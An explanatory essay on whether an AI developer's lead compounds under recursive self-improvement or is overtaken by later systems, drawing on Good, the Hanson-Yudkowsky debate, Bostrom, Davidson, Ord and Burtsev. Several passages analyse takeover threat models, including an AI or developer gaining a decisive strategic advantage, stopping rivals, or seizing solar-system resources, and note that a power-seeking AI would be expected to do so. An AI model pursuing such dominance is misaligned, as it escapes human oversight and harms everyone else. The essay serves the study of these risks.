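# Compounding head starts and leapfrogging by later AI systems

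## The question and where it came from

An AI system that does AI research can help build its successors. If those successors are better at research, they can build better ones still, and a small early lead may grow into one that no rival can close. This is a compounding head start. In leapfrogging, a later system starts with a better design, a better training method or more computing power, and passes the leader without repeating its steps. Writers on the future of AI have argued since at least 2008 about which effect is stronger, and the answer bears on whether one organisation or many will control the most advanced systems.

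Suppose one AI is the most capable in the world today and keeps improving. The company that runs it, or the AI itself if it plans that far ahead, has to judge whether a system nobody has built yet could overtake it. Existing rivals are easier to assess, since anyone can test their products and roughly estimate their computing power. A system that starts training in two years will use whatever methods researchers have found by then, so it is much harder to assess. Here, the *incumbent* is the AI system (or its developer) that is ahead at the start, and the *newcomer* is a system built later or a rival that starts behind.

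### Good's argument

The case for compounding goes back to I. J. Good, a mathematician who had been chief statistician in Alan Turing's wartime codebreaking team. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow and leave human intelligence far behind (text reproduced at organism.earth). This process is now usually called recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces better AI, which then does that research better.

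Good's argument doesn't settle how fast the explosion would be. It could take a weekend or a century, depending on how much each improvement helps with the next. The argument also compares machines with people and doesn't cover competition between machines. Good called the first ultraintelligent machine the last invention that people need ever make, but his argument is compatible with another laboratory building a second machine a year later that goes through the same explosion from a better starting design. Showing that the first machine's lead would be permanent requires a further premise about how the second machine's growth compares with the first's.

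Part of that comparison depends on what the machines use to improve. *Compute* is the computing power used to train models, run them and do experiments. *Algorithmic efficiency* measures how little compute a developer needs to reach a given capability, and it rises as methods improve. A chip can do only so much work at a time, but any number of developers can use a better training method at once if they get hold of it through publication, staff who change jobs, copying or theft. *Diffusion* is the spread of a leader's knowledge to followers. It lets a follower catch up with fewer resources than the leader used, but it cannot put the follower ahead on its own, because copying everything the leader knows only brings the follower level.

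### Three measures of a lead

"How far ahead?" has at least three meanings. The *capability ratio* is the leader's capability divided by the follower's. The *calendar lag* is the time since the leader had the follower's current capability. The *catch-up time* is how long the follower would need to match the leader if the leader stopped now. While both sides improve at the same steady exponential rate, all three stay constant and the two times are equal, so confusing them does little harm until the rates change.

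In a simplified example, capability is measured on a single scale, with the incumbent at 2 and the newcomer at 1, and both have been doubling every twelve months. AI then begins to speed up research at both companies, and the better AI helps more, so the incumbent's capability doubles every three months and the newcomer's every nine. After nine months, the incumbent has doubled three times, to 16, and the newcomer once, to 2.

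| | At the start | Nine months later |
|---|---|---|
| Incumbent's capability | 2 | 16 |
| Newcomer's capability | 1 | 2 |
| Capability ratio | 2 | 8 |
| Calendar lag | 12 months | 9 months |
| Catch-up time, at the newcomer's current pace | 12 months | 27 months |

The ratio has quadrupled and the catch-up time has more than doubled, yet the calendar lag has fallen from a year to nine months, because the incumbent was at the newcomer's current level of 2 only nine months earlier. A newspaper could truthfully report that the gap had narrowed, but this would mislead readers about the newcomer's prospects.

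The ratio depends on the scale used for the scores. Taking the square root of every score turns a ratio of 8 into about 2.8, although nothing in the world has changed. The two times stay the same under any such rescaling, since they depend only on who reached which level and when. But calculating the catch-up time requires a forecast. The 27 months in the table is based on the assumption that the newcomer never speeds up, but it probably would if better AI speeds up research.

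### The 2008 debate

In late 2008, the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated this question in a long series of blog posts, later collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). Yudkowsky expected a "fast, local increase in capability", nicknamed "foom" in the debate. "Fast" meant over weeks or hours rather than years or decades, and "local" meant inside one system, which would leave everyone else behind.

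The argument for speed rests on a feedback loop, which Yudkowsky illustrated with a bond that pays $10 a year. If the owner spends the interest, the total received grows in a straight line, reaching $30 after three years. If the owner buys more bonds with the interest, the total compounds. On this account, human science has closed only part of the loop, because knowledge helps produce more knowledge but the brains doing the work stay much the same. An AI could close the rest by improving itself. For example, it might solve the problem of finding a better algorithm for storing and retrieving memories as it would any other programming problem. If its own memory runs on the old algorithm, it can install the new one and take on the next problem as a more capable system.

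Yudkowsky did not think every such loop runs away. An optimising compiler (a program that makes other programs run faster) speeds up once when applied to its own code, then gains nothing more. EURISKO, a program by the AI researcher Doug Lenat that could revise its own rules of thumb, improved for a while and then stalled. Yudkowsky compared self-improvement to a nuclear chain reaction, which dies out if each neutron leads to 0.9994 more and grows if it leads to 1.0006. He concluded that a self-improving AI should either stall or improve explosively, and that a gentle takeoff would need diminishing returns of exactly the right strength. This argument is weaker than the bond analogy, because simple growth equations allow a good deal of moderate growth between the two extremes. Yudkowsky did not trust such equations to describe a self-improving AI, and relied more on the example of evolution,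 which had produced human brains without visibly running into diminishing returns. Hanson asked whether any published research had found this.

Hanson had opened with an imaginary company, UberTool, which plans to improve a set of tools by using them on each other, keeps the improvements to itself, and emerges only when it can dominate most industries. The nearest real case Hanson knew was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to use computers to build better computer tools. In 1968 his team gave the public its first look at a mouse, along with hypertext and video conferencing. Engelbart had seen what was coming well before almost anyone else, but he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. Hanson concluded that useful tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and that these usually build up across a large community of makers and users.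 One failed team is weak evidence, and Engelbart's tools never did the inventing themselves, the step Yudkowsky thought would make the difference.

The two disagreed less about speed than the debate's reputation suggests. Hanson thought past trends pointed to a jump in global growth rates of two or three orders of magnitude in the coming century, and accepted that the AI industry as a whole might grow very quickly. "But the real sticking point seems to be locality," Hanson wrote. If developers use common designs and draw on each other's work, they all speed up together. For one project to pull far ahead, it would need many powerful insights in quick succession that nobody else had. Twenty insights, each doubling a system's effectiveness and so making it just powerful enough to find the next, would multiply its effectiveness by about a million. Hanson thought even that would be nowhere near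 enough for a takeover, and saw little in the history of AI research to suggest that insights come in such quick succession.

Yudkowsky expected improvements to stay local because the AI programs of 2008 had such different designs that an advance in one was of little use in another. Even two copies of the same program, if they learned about apples separately, could not read each other's stored knowledge. Hanson answered that young technologies usually come in a wide variety of styles and then converge, after which improvements spread.

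Events have mostly supported Hanson on this point. The field converged on neural networks, and largely on a single design, the transformer, so an improvement that one laboratory finds will often work in another's models, although the first laboratory can keep it secret. However, Cyc, a huge hand-built database of facts that was Hanson's favourite example of shared content, plays no part in today's leading systems. The record since 2008 also tests only half of the dispute. People did the research for most of that time, so the record shows how ideas spread among human researchers, but little about a loop in which AI does most of the work.

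Early in the debate, Hanson listed factors that affect how much better the best competitor is than the rest. This list is probably the debate's most useful product for anyone trying to predict leads. Unequal resources widen the margin, as do earlier wins that help with later ones and designs in which a few choices decide everything. Leaks narrow it, as do shared standards (which make leaks easier to use) and competitors' dependence on one another's inputs. Yudkowsky agreed with every factor and added some, including how quickly a competitor's output becomes a resource for its next round of work. The two largely agreed about which quantities matter but disagreed about their size.

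Yudkowsky's position also gave the leading developer less assurance than the phrase "compounding head start" suggests. In a comment, he described three possible landscapes. If the terrain is smooth, nobody dominates even when everyone keeps secrets. If it is fairly steep, one participant can pull ahead by compound interest, but only if participants do not share their technology. If there are cliffs, a single further discovery can give its finder the option of taking over the world, even after years of sharing. He put AI in the third category, where the advantage goes to whoever makes the discovery first, and that need not be the developer who was leading before it. Hanson made the related point that big technological transitions in general add variance to a contest, which hurts the leader and gives hope to those behind.

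### Bostrom's front-runner

The philosopher Nick Bostrom took up the same problem in *Superintelligence* (2014). Bostrom asked whether one project would gain a *decisive strategic advantage*, meaning a lead in technology and other assets large enough to allow complete world domination. According to Katja Grace's chapter summary, *Superintelligence 7* (2014), the answer depends on the gap between the leading project and the next one. Much of Bostrom's analysis compares this gap with the length of the takeoff, the climb from roughly human-level AI to something far beyond it. The gap matters more when the takeoff is faster, and diffusion narrows it. In Bostrom's historical examples, the gap is a few months to a few years.

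If two projects begin takeoff six months apart and each takeoff lasts three weeks, the leader finishes before the follower begins. If each takeoff lasts ten years at a steady pace, the leader is never ahead by more than a twentieth of the total progress. Between these cases, the size of the lead also depends on whether growth accelerates. If it does, a project that starts only slightly later can still be far less capable when the leader reaches superintelligence.

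Grace's summary also includes a dissent by the AI researcher Paul Christiano. Christiano argued that new technologies normally spread, and that a small group with a better one still does research more slowly than the rest of the world combined, unless its advantage outweighs its small size. The group also has good reason to sell or lease its technology, which is worth more the more widely people use it. Christiano estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold rise in productivity to outcompete the world. By the same arithmetic, a developer spending a hundred billion dollars would need only a 100-fold rise, so the objection weakens as leading developers grow. In the discussion below the summary, Grace raised a different difficulty. As long as most of the improvement in the leader's system comes from outside, the rest of the world is presumably improving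 about as fast, so a leader can break away only once its own AI supplies much of its progress.

In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) argued from historical analogies that a break-away does not require a sudden takeoff. Kokotajlo's later *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* conceded that a key argument in the original was flawed and offered an improved version, for a takeoff like the Industrial Revolution but ten to a hundred times faster.

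The answer matters a great deal to an incumbent. If leads compound, an incumbent that gets far enough ahead is safe from everyone who improves by the same means, so it has a strong incentive to get there quickly, even if that means taking less care. It could then stop for months to test its systems without those rivals catching up. If leads do not compound, improvement alone never makes it safe, however far ahead it gets. Each pause uses up part of the lead, and lasting security has to come from something else, such as an agreement with rivals or the power to stop them. *The polarity problem draft* describes gaining the power to stop rivals as a natural first expectation about a power-seeking AI that gets far enough ahead. A newcomer must enter early if leads compound, but if they do not, it may do better to wait for a new method than to race the incumbent on the old one.

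## What a head start is worth under different laws of growth

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes a "dominance doctrine" whose followers believe that once AI does all the research, each developer's progress will depend only on how good its best AI is. They conclude that any gap between the leader and the rest "could only grow over time". That conclusion holds only under some laws of growth, and one simple equation is enough to show which ones.

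### Three regimes

Let A be a system's capability, and suppose that it improves at the speed

dA/dt = kA^p

The constant k sets the pace of improvement and reflects compute, staff, the quality of research methods and similar factors. The *feedback exponent*, p, sets how strongly present capability affects the speed of improvement. Doubling capability multiplies that speed by 2^p, which is about 1.4 if p is 1/2, 2 if p is 1, and 4 if p is 2.

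Whether the capability ratio between two systems grows or shrinks depends on their percentage growth rates. Dividing the speed by A gives a growth rate of kA^(p−1). If p is below 1, this rate falls as A rises, so the more capable system grows by a smaller percentage each month and the ratio shrinks. If p is exactly 1, both systems grow by the same percentage and the ratio stays constant. If p is above 1, the more capable system grows by a larger percentage and the ratio grows.

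For any p other than 1, the solution is A(t) = [A₀^(1−p) + (1−p)kt]^(1/(1−p)), where A₀ is the starting capability. The table shows an example with a 10% lead and k = 1 per year.

| | p = 1/2 | p = 1 | p = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solution | (√A₀ + kt/2)² | A₀e^(kt) | A₀/(1 − kA₀t) |
| Time elapsed | 10 years | 10 years | 0.9 years |
| Incumbent, starting at 1.1 | 36.6 | 24,229 | 110 |
| Newcomer, starting at 1 | 36 | 22,026 | 10 |
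| Capability ratio | 1.016 | 1.1 | 11 |
| Calendar lag | 36 days | 35 days | 33 days |

With p = 1/2, the 10% lead shrinks to 1.6% in ten years, although the absolute gap grows from 0.1 to about 0.6. With p = 2, the same lead grows to 11 to 1 in less than eleven months. About three days later the incumbent's curve becomes vertical, which mathematicians call a singularity, and the newcomer's follows 33 days after that. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes sustained growth of this kind as a strong assumption. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, doubts that anyone in the field expects capability to become infinite. The equation may still accurately describe a long period of growth before some limit slows it.

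The bottom row of the table is the most surprising, because the calendar lag stays constant at about five weeks in all three cases. The newcomer follows the incumbent's path, so the lag is the time that path takes to rise from 1 to 1.1. But how much a system improves in those five weeks varies widely. When p is 1/2, a system ten years into its growth improves by less than 2%, and when p is 2, a system that has reached 10 improves elevenfold.

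The catch-up time is also constant, because a newcomer that keeps growing under the same law reaches each of the leader's past levels after the same delay. A forecast that ignores acceleration overestimates this time. If a newcomer at 10 kept its current growth rate, it would take 88 days to reach 110, but its growth speeds up and it gets there in 33. When p is above 1, the ratio between the leader's capability and the newcomer's therefore grows, while the time the newcomer needs to catch up stays the same.

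Leads can also compound without a singularity. Under one law that Ord discusses, dA/dt = A log A, capability grows faster than any exponential but stays finite at every date. This could happen if each AI researcher's contribution were proportional to the logarithm of the number of AI researchers. With time in years, a 10% lead under this law grows to about 30% after one year, and after three years the leader is nearly seven times as capable as the follower.

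### Where the exponent comes from

Ord traces the power law to a standard model of innovation by the economist Charles Jones. In that model, new ideas arrive at a rate proportional to L^λ × A^(1−β), where L is the number of researchers and A is the level of technology. The exponent λ is at most 1 because researchers working at the same time duplicate one another's efforts, and β is above zero because ideas get harder to find as the easy ones run out. With a fixed number of human researchers, technology grows more slowly than exponentially.

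Automation changes the result. If the researchers are AIs running on a fixed stock of compute, doubling their efficiency doubles the number that the same chips can run. L becomes proportional to A, and the feedback exponent becomes p = 1 + λ − β. It exceeds 1 when λ is greater than β, or equivalently when λ/β exceeds 1. The gain from extra researchers then outweighs the growing difficulty of the work. The ratio λ/β is the *returns to research*, r, the number of doublings of software efficiency from each doubling of total research effort.

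Raising p above 1 does not by itself make a small lead decisive. If p is 1.2, a 10% lead compounds, but the ratio rises only from 1.1 to about 1.5 by the time the newcomer has improved a thousandfold. The ratio reaches 11 after the newcomer improves tenfold if p is 2, but only after it improves more than three-million-fold if p is 1.2. If there is limited room for improvement, an exponent slightly above 1 makes little difference to who wins.

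*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) derives the same threshold in a different way. In its model, capability x is a logarithmic measure of how cheaply AI can do a fixed set of research tasks. A small rise in x makes AI research more productive, to the extent that the potential benefit survives testing and is built into the next system. It also makes further progress harder. Burtsev divides the first effect by the second and calls the result a reproduction number, a term from epidemiology. Small differences in capability grow from one development cycle to the next if this number is above 1 and fade if it is below 1. If there are no delays and both effects are constant, the model reduces to the power law above, and the reproduction number is above 1 exactly when p is.

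In this model, fast progress is poor evidence that leads will compound. A large research budget can produce rapid growth even when the reproduction number is below 1, and a system that has just passed the threshold may accelerate too slowly for anyone to notice. Burtsev adds that existing data are not enough to estimate the strengths of the two effects separately. Ord cautions that although an exponent above 1 over some range is evidence of explosive growth, whether a singularity follows depends on the whole relationship, including ranges nobody has observed.

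The exponent, like the capability ratio, depends on the scale used to measure A. The ratings of chess programs have risen roughly in a straight line, but Ord points out that a rating is the logarithm of an underlying playing strength, which has grown exponentially. For rival AI developers, a sensible scale is the amount of research a system can do in a day with a given amount of compute, since that research produces the next system.

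### Why identical rivals never swap places

The incumbent stays ahead in every column of the table. It would do so under any reasonably smooth growth law that is the same for both sides, because the newcomer follows the incumbent's path after a fixed delay and capability keeps rising.

Another proof covers laws that change over time. Suppose the newcomer caught up at some moment. The two systems would then have the same capability and follow the same law, so running the equation backwards would give them the same past. That contradicts the incumbent's initial lead, so the newcomer never catches up. The ratio of the incumbent's capability to the newcomer's rises under faster-than-exponential growth, and falls toward one without reaching it under slower growth.

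Growing compute does not change this if both developers have the same amount. Suppose the speed of improvement is proportional to compute, and both developers' compute rises tenfold. They now do in one month what used to take ten, so a 35-day lag shrinks to about 3.5 days. With p = 1, the capability ratio is still exactly 1.1. In Burtsev's model too, extra compute or effort speeds up the whole process, but it does not determine whether leads grow or fade unless it also changes the research loop itself.

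To overtake the incumbent and stay ahead, the newcomer needs a better method, more inputs or a higher ceiling. A larger k can represent a better method. If the newcomer's k is 20% higher, it erases the 10% lead in about half a year under all three laws. With the same advantage, erasing a tenfold lead takes about 11.5 years with p = 1 and about 22 years with p = 1/2. With p = 2, the newcomer never catches up, because the incumbent's curve becomes vertical first.

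When p = 2, a system's curve becomes vertical at time 1/(kA₀), so the newcomer reaches that point first only if its advantage in k is larger than the incumbent's advantage in starting capability. In general, the ratio of the two k values must exceed the capability ratio raised to the power p − 1. The required advantage grows if the newcomer waits. At the start of the example, it needs a method more than 10% better, but if it enters at level 10 after 0.9 years, it needs a method more than eleven times better.

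Biologists have studied the same equation to understand competition between self-copying molecules before life began. Karev and Koonin (2013), in *Parabolic replicator dynamics and the principle of minimum Tsallis information gain*, solved it for many competing types at once. When the exponent p is below 1, each type's final share depends only on its rate constant k, not on its head start. At p = 1/2, shares are proportional to k², so a type that is 20% faster ends up 44% more common. Researchers in this field summarise the regimes as "survival of everybody" below 1, survival of the fittest at 1, and "survival of the common" above 1.

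A compounding head start has a biological counterpart. *Evolutionary Game-Theoretic Approach to the Population Dynamics of Early Replicators* (Mariano and Fontanari, 2024) examines a fixed-size population of two types of molecule, each producing an enzyme that helps its own kind multiply. In the version with infinitely many molecules, the type with the higher product of efficiency and population share wins. A new type that makes up 1% of the population must therefore be more than 99 times as efficient as the established type to win, and an extremely rare one fails however efficient it is. Mariano and Fontanari call the established type's success a "once-forever" decision.

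AI developers differ from these molecules in ways that favour newcomers. A new molecule starts as a single copy, whereas a new AI developer can start with published methods, experienced staff and chips it can buy. Its first system may be nearly as capable as the incumbent's, and it would then need only a modestly better method to overtake it, even if the exponent is large. Established molecules also use up the space that a new type needs, whereas an AI developer that improves its own system does not automatically take anything away from a rival.

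### Could one country outgrow the rest?

Tom Davidson applied the p = 2 case to whole economies in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). The argument starts from *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all the mental work that people do, combined here with robots that do the physical work. Today, a richer country cannot simply buy a larger workforce. After AGI, it could spend its output on more AI and robots, which would produce more output to spend. Davidson's simplest version is

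Y(t) = Y₀/(1 − kY₀t)

where Y is a country's output and Y₀ is its output at the start. The larger economy grows faster, and its share of the world total approaches 100%.

A worked example in the article shows how a constant lag turns into dominance. If the leading economy is 50% larger than its rival and both grow at 3% a year, the leader is about 14 years ahead. It stays 14 years ahead if both follow the same accelerating path. But once output doubles every two years, a 14-year lead amounts to seven doublings, and the leader's economy is 128 times as large as its rival's. Davidson thinks even faster doublings are possible at the limits of technology, but acknowledges that most economists do not expect AGI to speed up growth much.

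The argument's first difficulty is trade. Countries that trade extensively grow together, so the argument should compare trading blocs rather than countries. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If five separate economies split the rest equally, the United States would outgrow each of them, but if the five pooled their efforts, they would start three times as large as the United States and outgrow it. Under this law, a country or bloc needs more than half of world output to outgrow everyone else combined.

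Davidson thinks this condition is within reach. Britain's share of world output rose from about 1% to 8% between 1500 and 1900. A similar eightfold rise relative to the rest of the world would take the United States from 25% to roughly 70%. The United States and its allies together already produce slightly more than half.

Likewise, a group of smaller AI laboratories that share their research can outgrow a leader that none of them could match alone. Burtsev finds a related effect in a model of several connected laboratories, where exchange between them can make improvements compound across the group even when no member's own research loop is strong enough to sustain compounding.

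No country is self-sufficient, however, and cutting off trade would be expensive. Making advanced chips requires specialised firms in several countries, and a country that stopped trading with them would have to reinvent much of their work. Davidson imagines a break that temporarily cuts every country's output to a third of its previous level. A country with more than half of world output would still have more than half afterwards, and at these growth rates it could recover quickly. It could also separate gradually, or use the threat of separation to negotiate trade on terms that preserve its lead.

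If 51 of 100 people with equal resources join forces to outgrow the other 49, 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. Anyone who foresees this has a reason not to join. Davidson does not find this decisive, because a shared ideology could hold the group together and a government could prevent part of its own country from breaking away.

Davidson is more concerned about the diffusion of technology between countries, which the equation leaves out. Diffusion helped Japan and China grow rapidly in the 20th century. Forethought tentatively concludes that the leading AI country could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only through a concerted effort to keep its technology from spreading. This would mean blocking many profitable sales by its own companies.

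Davidson also considers whether one company could overtake the rest of the world, which depends heavily on how fast its capital doubles. Suppose that a company has sole use of the best AI for nine months and starts with $1 trillion of factories, robots and other physical capital, against about $400 trillion in the rest of the world. Its capital would reach $512 trillion, enough to overtake the rest of the world, if it doubled every month, but less than $2 trillion if it doubled once a year. Davidson estimated a doubling time of about a year immediately after AGI, but later thought that faster doubling was more plausible if AI software first improved a great deal.

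### When improvement comes in generations

The equations so far treat improvement as continuous, with each tiny gain immediately helping to produce the next. But real AI systems improve in steps, because a developer has to design, train and test a new system before it can help with research. Ord calls the time each step takes the *generation time*, and shows that it matters more for a singularity than the size of each improvement.

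If the generation time is fixed, there can be no singularity, because only a finite number of generations fit before any given date and each adds a finite amount. For example, under a step-by-step version of p = 2, each generation adds the square of the previous system's capability. Capability then grows much faster than exponentially but is still finite on every date.

Ord's theorem gives two conditions that are jointly necessary and sufficient for a singularity in such a model. Generation times must shrink fast enough that infinitely many generations fit into a finite period. Capability must also grow without limit over the generations, though the steps can keep getting smaller. Suppose the nth generation takes 1/n years. These times shrink towards zero, but their sum is infinite, so there is no singularity however large the improvements are. If the nth generation instead takes 1/n^1.01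 years, the sum is finite, and even a gain of 1/n in each generation produces a singularity.

When each generation takes less time than the last, a constant lead in time becomes a growing lead in generations. In a 1985 model by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, AI researchers design faster computers and then run on them. If the first doubling of speed takes two years, the next takes one, the next takes six months, and the series ends in a singularity after four years. A rival that starts three months later and follows the same schedule is at first an eighth of a generation behind. Three weeks before the incumbent's four years are up, the rival is still three months behind, but it has completed only three generations to the incumbent's six.

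Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can fall to zero. Developing a new way to make chips can take decades, and designing a better training process takes months. An AI can revise the software tools around it in seconds, but those tools are only a small part of what makes it good at research, so repeated revisions would soon stop helping. With a minimum generation time, an intelligence explosion would begin at the pace of human research, accelerate as AI took over the work, settle at a fast but steady exponential rate, and finally level off.

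A fixed lead in time would be worth more once growth speeds up. Suppose that capability doubles once a year at first and once a month after full automation, and that one developer is always three months ahead. In the first phase, its system is about 1.2 times as capable as its rival's. During the acceleration, the ratio rises to 8, because three months now contain three doublings, and it then stays at 8 because both developers are growing at the same rate again. Ord warns that recursive self-improvement would widen the gap to a rival a few months behind in this way and make a winner-take-all outcome more likely. On these assumptions, though, the lead grows only by a limited factor, which depends on how far the doubling time falls.

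Burtsev derives a similar limit for small leads. If a research gain takes a fixed time to produce a better system, each cycle can multiply a small lead by at most the reproduction number, however much money and compute the developers spend. With a reproduction number of 2 and a delay of six months, a 10% lead takes at least about a year and a half to become a twofold lead. Shortening the cycle removes this limit.

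Generations also make it harder to see who is ahead. Suppose the incumbent releases a new system every January and July, and the newcomer every April and October. Each release is 1.5 times as capable as that developer's previous one. In January, the incumbent's new system scores 1.2 and the newcomer's October system scores 1. The newcomer takes the lead in April with 1.5, loses it in July when the incumbent reaches 1.8, and retakes it in October with 2.25. The lead will change with every release for as long as this pattern continues.

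The alternation requires a lead smaller than one generation's gain. If the incumbent's January system had scored 2, the newcomer's 1.5 in April would have fallen short, and so would its 2.25 in October, when the incumbent's latest system would have scored 3. When the developers do alternate, neither overtakes the other for good. A smooth curve through the newcomer's releases passes through about 1.22 in January, so the newcomer's underlying trend is 2% ahead of the incumbent's throughout.

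Larger improvements alone do not stop the lead from alternating. Suppose each generation adds the square of the previous system's capability, with the incumbent starting at 1 and the newcomer at 1.5. The incumbent's releases score 1, 2, 6 and 42, and the newcomer's alternate with them, scoring 1.5, 3.75, 17.8 and 335. Each new release takes the lead, and the newcomer's margin over the incumbent's latest system grows from 1.5-fold to eightfold. This follows from the no-crossing result, because the same rule applied to a higher score always gives a higher score. To stay in front when its rival releases a system, an incumbent needs a lead of more than a generation, and the most direct way to get one is to shorten its own generations. Ord suggests that governments might require leading laboratories to report their generation times.

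### Ceilings and the limits of technology

The simplest equation with a limit is logistic growth, dA/dt = kA(1 − A/K), where K is the highest capability the system can reach. Growth is nearly exponential at first and slows as A approaches K. With k = 1 per year and a ceiling of 100, a 10% lead shrinks to about 5% by the time the newcomer reaches 50, and to 0.04% after ten years. The newcomer is still 35 days behind, but 35 days of growth so close to the ceiling adds almost no capability.

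If growth is faster than exponential before it reaches the ceiling, the ratio rises and then collapses. Suppose p = 2, the speed of improvement is multiplied by the same factor (1 − A/K), and the ceiling is 1,000. An incumbent that starts 10% ahead becomes about 82 times as capable as the newcomer. The newcomer then makes the same climb, and the ratio falls back to 1. It stays above 10 for only about 33 days. This temporary lead matters only if the incumbent can use it to do something lasting in that time.

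Bostrom compared the length of a takeoff with the gap between projects, and Burtsev's illustrative scenarios show how widely that length could vary. Burtsev uses two arbitrary levels of capability, both below a fixed ceiling, to represent AGI and superintelligence. Getting from AGI to superintelligence takes 72 years without recursive improvement and about five and a half months in the fastest scenario. Burtsev chose the parameters to show different kinds of behaviour, not as forecasts.

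A ceiling also gives newcomers an opening if it comes from the incumbent's methods rather than from physics. Ord lists several places where progress might stop, including the best possible silicon chip, the best possible neural network, the limits of the available training data, and flaws in the AI that began the process. Any of these could stall an intelligence explosion well below what physics allows. The no-crossing result then no longer guarantees the incumbent's lead, because a newcomer with a different design can have a higher ceiling. If the incumbent has levelled off at 100 and the newcomer's design can reach 200, the newcomer will eventually pass it, however late it starts. In Burtsev's model, a major scientific advance raises the ceiling and can start a new period of self-amplifying growth, so a series of them could give newcomers several opportunities.

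At the limits of technology, no better design is possible, so rivals that get there with the same resources are equally capable, whatever order they arrived in. A rival can no longer overtake the incumbent with a better design, but the incumbent has also lost its technological advantage. Any remaining advantage comes from resources, because a developer with more chips and energy can run more systems, or larger ones. A rival that acquires more of both can therefore still overtake the incumbent.

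This gives an incumbent a reason to turn a temporary technological lead into a lasting lead in resources. Forethought describes how a country might do this. Suppose its far more advanced technology has raised its share of world output to 90%. Once it reaches the limits of technology, other countries catch up and its share falls. But if it has already claimed the solar system's energy and materials, its dominance can last. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches Earth, so these resources would far exceed everything its rivals have there.

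Davidson is unsure whether a country could claim more than its share in this way. A country that produces 60% of world output might get only 60% of the new resources, particularly if the others understand what is at stake and act in time. The race would then preserve the leader's position without improving it. If instead the first to arrive could take almost everything, even a short-lived lead in technology could permanently determine who holds the most resources.

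## How strongly AI now speeds up AI research

A small lead grows if the feedback exponent p is above 1, but nobody can observe p directly. Researchers instead estimate the returns to research, r, by comparing how fast software has improved with how much work the improvement took. More recently, they have also measured how much current AI speeds up work at the companies that build it.

### Estimating the returns to research

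Both numbers come from Jones's model of innovation, which economists call a semi-endogenous growth model. Let S be the efficiency of AI software and R the research effort that goes into improving it. Then

dS/dt = kR^λ S^(1−β)

where λ again allows for duplicated work and β for ideas getting harder to find. Dividing by S gives a growth rate of kR^λ S^(−β), which stays constant only if R^λ rises as fast as S^β. If effort grows at x% a year and software at y%, this means that λx = βy, so

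r = λ/β = y/x

A researcher can therefore estimate r without knowing λ or β. If software efficiency doubles every year while effort doubles every two years, r is 2.

In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson give a simple example in which AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. One AI writes a paper a month, and two papers double efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two AIs. If the next doubling takes three papers, the two AIs finish it in a month and a half. If the work keeps rising by half each time, every doubling takes three-quarters as long as the one before, and the series reaches a singularity after eight months. If the work triples each time, the doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress keeps slowing. If the work doubles each time, the pace stays constant because the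 workforce also doubles. The value of r is 1 in this constant case, about 1.7 in the accelerating one and about 0.6 in the slowing one.

The exponent p passes 1 when r does, since p = 1 + λ(1 − 1/r). An r of 2 gives a p of 1.5 if λ is 1, but only 1.15 if λ is 0.3. Leads therefore grow when r is above 1, but how quickly they grow also depends on λ.

Most of Forethought's estimates of r come from Epoch AI, a research group that compared efficiency gains in several fields with the number of people working in them.

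| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Learning by trial and error (data needed) | 1.6 |
| Solving logical formulas | 3.5 |
| Linear programming (a kind of optimisation) | 1.1 |
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 |

Image recognition is the most relevant of these to modern AI, but its plausible range is wide, from 0.8 to 2.4. The last row is a much rougher estimate that divides a typical efficiency gain of 28% a year by the roughly 7% annual growth in American programming jobs and computer science degrees.

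These figures mostly leave out improvements in what AI can do and gains from better prompting and fine-tuning, so Forethought raised its overall estimate to between 1 and 4. It then cut this to between 0.5 and 2, because the researchers behind the historical gains had more computing power every year, whereas AIs working on a fixed stock of chips would not. Leads could grow or shrink within that range.

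Even an r below 1 could give an incumbent a large temporary lead. If r is 0.7 and the first doubling after full automation takes a month, software improves about thirtyfold in the first year. A rival that automates its research three months later would start with a software gap of about fivefold, which would shrink to less than twofold by the end of the incumbent's first year.

### How far the loop could run

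Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, turned these estimates into a forecast. Their model starts when a company can replace each human researcher with 30 equally able AIs, each thinking 30 times as fast. The company's compute then stays constant. Research effort combines labour L with compute for experiments C:

R = L^α C^(1−α)

Labour grows in proportion to software but is only one of the two inputs, so the returns to research fall to λα/β and the feedback exponent becomes p = 1 + λα − β.

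Davidson and Houlden start from the figure of 1.4 for image recognition and adjust it five times. They double it to 2.8 because better training produces smarter AIs as well as cheaper ones, and raise it to 4 to account for improvements made after the main training run. They lower it to 3 because compute for experiments no longer grows, and to 1.7 because researchers can no longer pick the easy ideas that each new scale of hardware makes available. Finally, they lower it to 1.2 because they expect returns to worsen as software improves.

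Each step involves a judgement. The doubling at the start, for instance, is a compromise between experiments that suggest a factor of 1.7 and studies of human productivity that suggest 2.5. If the factor is 1.7, the same adjustments give a result of almost exactly 1. Davidson and Houlden use a range of 0.4 to 3.6 and put the chance that progress keeps accelerating after the initial jump at about 60%.

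Davidson and Houlden also estimate how much more efficient training could become. Training the first AI that can automate research might take 10^28 operations, while a human brain performs perhaps 10^24 in thirty years of learning. Matching human learning would therefore make training about 10,000 times as efficient. Human learning is itself far from the limit, since people see little data, spend few hours on relevant material and cannot copy what they know directly into another brain. They think efficiency could rise by a factor of between 10^6 and 10^16, equivalent to 6 to 16 years of AI progress at recent rates, and they call this a massive uncertainty. For comparison, one of the largest gains Epoch has found was a hundredfold increase over three years, around the time of GPT-2.

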